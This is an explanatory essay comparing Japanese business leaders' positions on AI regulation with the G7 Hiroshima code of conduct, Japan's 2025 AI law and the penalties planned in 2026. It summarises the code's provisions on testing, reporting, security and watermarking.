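Takeshi Niinami did not mention the G7 talks in his October 2023 paper, but this proves little, because the G7 published the code five days later. He could have known roughly what the code would contain, since on 19 October Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023) described a draft with eleven items, including copyright protection and steps to reduce risks during development. But his paper was about other subjects, and he had little reason to comment on an unfinished text that he may have known only from the newspapers.

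After the code was published, the government brought it to the AI Strategy Council, where Keizai Doyukai had no seat. According to the council's minutes, AI戦略会議 (2023), the agenda for 7 November 2023 combined the Hiroshima process with planned guidelines for business and included how to make sure that companies followed them. Niinami's next paper for the New Capitalism Council, almost four months after the code, dealt with wages and automation.

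The chairs also speak at press conferences, and the association publishes proposals of its own, so one of them may well have commented elsewhere.

### What the G7 asks developers to do

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. Each has almost the same heading as one of the eleven guiding principles, followed by more detailed instructions. The code is meant for developers of the most advanced systems, and companies, universities and public bodies can all endorse it.

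Under the first action, developers should test their systems at several points, above all before release, using their own staff, independent outsiders and methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should also keep records of their data and decisions so that they can trace a problem to its source. The G7 wanted the tests to cover risks "whether accidental or intentional". These include systems that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, copy themselves or train other models, as well as bias, disinformation and breaches of privacy.

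After release, developers should keep looking for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and fix what they find. The G7 encourages them to make it easy for outsiders to report problems, for example by paying rewards. They should share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society, while protecting intellectual property.

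Developers should also publish a report on every significant new release, covering the test results, the system's limits, and the uses it is and isn't suited to. A company that wants to use a model to answer its customers could check this report first.

The code's security provisions cover hackers, physical break-ins and disloyal employees. Developers should restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

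Where technically feasible, the G7 also wants developers to mark AI-made content, for example with a watermark, and to offer tools for checking whether their system made it. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

The remaining actions cover risk-management policies, safety research, technical standards, work on problems such as climate change and health, and the handling of training data. On copyright, the G7 only encourages developers to adopt appropriate safeguards, which is much less than the disclosure rules the Japanese newspaper publishers had asked for.

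The G7 qualified many of these requests with phrases such as "where appropriate". It set no pass mark for the tests and no deadline for reporting an incident, and it did not define precisely which systems count as advanced, so two developers could both endorse the code and do very different amounts of work. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, nevertheless call the framework that includes the code a promising sign of international agreement on responsible AI development.

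The December version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, also covers companies that only use AI. They should apply the eleven principles where these fit their role, though the G7 recognised that only developers can carry out some of them. In the twelfth principle, the G7 asks everyone to improve their own digital skills and, where appropriate, other people's, and encourages them to share information about new risks. For instance, an insurer that buys a chatbot might train its staff to check the answers and report dangerous ones to the supplier.

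### Where the chairs and the G7 differ

Sakurada could have supported the code without contradicting himself, because he objected to government restrictions on development and a voluntary code imposes no legal restrictions. He would probably have liked the tone as well, since the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) discusses the opportunities AI offers before the risks. Niinami's interests overlap with the ninth action, under which developers should prioritize problems such as global health and should also support training for workers.

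The two positions differ mainly on who should prevent harm and when. Sakurada's rule would apply to a fraudster who clones a man's voice to get money from his mother, but it would place no duty on the company that made the voice-cloning program. Under the code, if the program counts as an advanced system, its maker should consider such fraud before release, watch for it afterwards and, if possible, watermark the audio. A watermark would not help the mother, who can't run a detection tool during a phone call, but it might help the police identify the program if someone recorded the call.

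Unlike Sakurada's rule, the code also covers the accident with the cleaning products, because the G7 included accidental risks. Under the code, the developer of the model behind the shop's chatbot should test for dangerous advice and publish the model's limits. If the developer had publicly warned against using the model for safety advice, the shop might find it harder to deny in court that it could have foreseen the damage.

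Sakurada and the G7 both wanted companies to disclose more. Sakurada asked the government to survey businesses about how they used generative AI, while the G7 wanted developers to report on what their systems could do. A government would learn more from both than from either alone. For example, the survey might show that many shops let chatbots answer safety questions, and the developers' reports might show how often the answers are wrong.

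They also differed on future regulation. Sakurada treated minimal regulation as a general principle. The G7 asked developers to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and let each country implement the actions in its own way. Making some of the actions compulsory later would be consistent with the code, but harder to reconcile with Sakurada's principle.

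### Keidanren on international rules

Keidanren, the federation of companies and industry associations, did comment on the Hiroshima process while it was under way. Its chair had said almost nothing about AI at the council meeting in April 2023, but on 9 June, less than three weeks after the summit, a Keidanren task force published *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023). The task force wanted Japan to take the initiative on international rules for generative AI, both in the Hiroshima process and at the OECD. It also argued that Japan needed to be able to build its own models, partly because a country without that ability might struggle to lead rule-making.

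The task force wanted "guardrails" for generative AI. It called for clear responsibilities throughout the industry and for users to learn more about AI, rather than leaving all the effort to developers and service providers. This resembles the twelfth principle, which the G7 added six months later.

Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023) went into more detail. It came out on 17 October, thirteen days before the G7 published the code. Keidanren wanted appropriate regulation of AI that affects human life, human rights or other fundamental matters, and no excessive limits on other AI. It preferred to respect voluntary efforts and to consider non-binding rules and market pressure as well as legislation. It also asked the government to make its guidelines specific enough for companies to know what to expect.

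Keidanren wanted lighter rules than Rengo, the trade union confederation, did. Its rules would depend on what AI affects, whereas Sakurada's approach depends on what the user intends. A hospital that relies on an unreliable diagnostic system could come under the rules Keidanren had in mind, even if it means no harm. Keidanren was therefore closer to the G7, which asked developers to do more where the risks are greater.

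Keidanren had commercial reasons to care about international rules. It worried that countries working separately would produce inconsistent or excessive restrictions, and asked the government to keep Japan's rules in line with those elsewhere. It expected rule-making to help Japan compete abroad, and wanted Japan to have a say in how foreign AI companies publish their specifications. It also wanted protection against foreign governments that demand Japanese companies' data, algorithms or models. A manufacturer that sells in many countries would rather design one product than several, without handing over its trade secrets.

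In April 2023, Sakurada mentioned other countries' plans only as a reason for Japan not to follow them. The contrast with Keidanren may exaggerate how much the two groups disagreed, though, because Keidanren wrote long proposals on AI, while Keizai Doyukai's chairs wrote a page or two on whatever the New Capitalism Council was discussing.

### Guidelines and a law without penalties

In April 2024 the government published its AI Guidelines for Business. A government study group's later draft report (内閣府, Cabinet Office) describes them as Japan's unified guide to AI governance, produced after the Hiroshima framework in response to discussions at home and abroad. The guidelines partly met the request that Kentaro Kawabe of Z Holdings had made a year earlier for a single set of government principles. The current edition of *AI Guidelines for Business* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications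 and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, 2026) still has a section on the Hiroshima principles.

In its interim summary, the study group also proposed that the state issue guidelines in line with the Hiroshima process and that businesses cooperate. The Diet passed the AI law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office says the law is meant to encourage innovation while dealing with risk, because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about it.

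According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), a news article on the planned revision of the AI law, Article 7 of the current law calls for businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Article 16 lets the state gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Neither provision carries a penalty.

Article 16 covers AI developed or used "for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods". "Wrongful purposes" is close to Sakurada's test of intent, but "inappropriate methods" is broader and might cover a shop that never tested its chatbot. In practice, the shop would receive advice, and the customer would still have to sue. The law also covers research and development, not only use.

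The government's power to gather information also resembles the survey Sakurada wanted. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group wrote that some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with an investigation under Article 16, 日本時事新聞 reported.

### Planned penalties

The working group began its review of the AI law on 28 October 2026. One of its seven members represents Keidanren, and none is listed as representing Keizai Doyukai. At the first meeting, some members said that Article 16 worked only in part, and that the government might now need a law to make companies disclose certain information. One pointed out that laws for particular industries apply close to the point of use, which leaves model development and testing without rules. Use-based regulation has the same gap. Others warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule applied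 to them.

On 11 November the group's secretariat proposed new legal duties, limited to certain serious risks, for companies that supply AI above a certain level of capability. It thought existing laws and non-binding guidance could deal with most problems involving people and companies that use AI. Sakurada had asked for almost the reverse in 2023, when he wanted any new restrictions to apply to the use of AI.

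The outline that followed on 18 November was more reassuring for business. The working group wrote that it would not be appropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and that Japan should keep promoting both. Suppliers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, because criminals could use their systems for cyberattacks or terrorism, or the systems could behave in unexpected ways. The government could ask these companies for information and recommend safety measures. It would penalize them for refusing to comply, but not directly for having poor safeguards.

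Most Keizai Doyukai members would probably notice little change. The group was wary of imposing the same duties on companies that only build someone else's AI into their own services, since the supplier would already have made it safe. The duties would cover foreign suppliers if enough people in Japan used their systems, but the group had not yet decided how capable a system must be for the duties to apply.

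The companies that gave evidence to the working group disagreed about how far regulation should go. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers. It also proposed that voluntary reports under the G7's Hiroshima process count towards Japan's new legal duty to report. Google advised against rigid rules and any duties before release. Following that advice would leave out the code's pre-release measures, which differ most from Sakurada's approach. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that the burden would fall unevenly on companies taking precautions in Japan if the rules did not cover services supplied from abroad.

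*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that on 27 November a government panel outlined a bill requiring suppliers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. The government wants to submit the bill to the Diet early. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum penalties at a fine of ¥100 million, about $628,000, and a year in prison for individuals. The fine would be small for a large AI company. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

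The government is also considering again who should pay when AI causes a loss. A panel of twelve experts met for the first time on 24 November to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or booking hotels on a user's behalf. If an agent buys the wrong thing, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027. According to 日本時事新聞, the panel is also considering how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The panel's conclusions may matter more than the new penalties to companies that use AI but do not develop it.

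### Yamaguchi's warning about cyberattacks

Akio Yamaguchi, Keizai Doyukai's chair since January 2026, spoke about AI and cyberattacks on 6 October, three weeks before the working group first met. He cited a survey in which cases of attackers using AI had risen 56 per cent in a year, and said the dark side of AI had become noticeable, according to TV Asahi's *不正アクセス 同友会トップが警鐘* (2026). He urged companies to fix weaknesses in their systems and to treat security as an investment instead of a cost. He also warned that the damage would be greater if attackers published information that only the targeted company or only Japan had.

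Yamaguchi talked more readily about the dangers of AI than Sakurada, who had warned against blind wariness in 2023. But his advice was for the companies that criminals attack, and the TV Asahi story does not mention any request for new duties on AI developers, who would bear the main burden under the planned bill. The two approaches are compatible, since a company should fix its own systems whether or not developers make their models harder to misuse.

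The news coverage consulted contains no comment by Yamaguchi on the planned penalties. He may have a professional interest in them, because IBM supplies AI to other businesses and the government's capability threshold could determine whether the new duties apply to the company.
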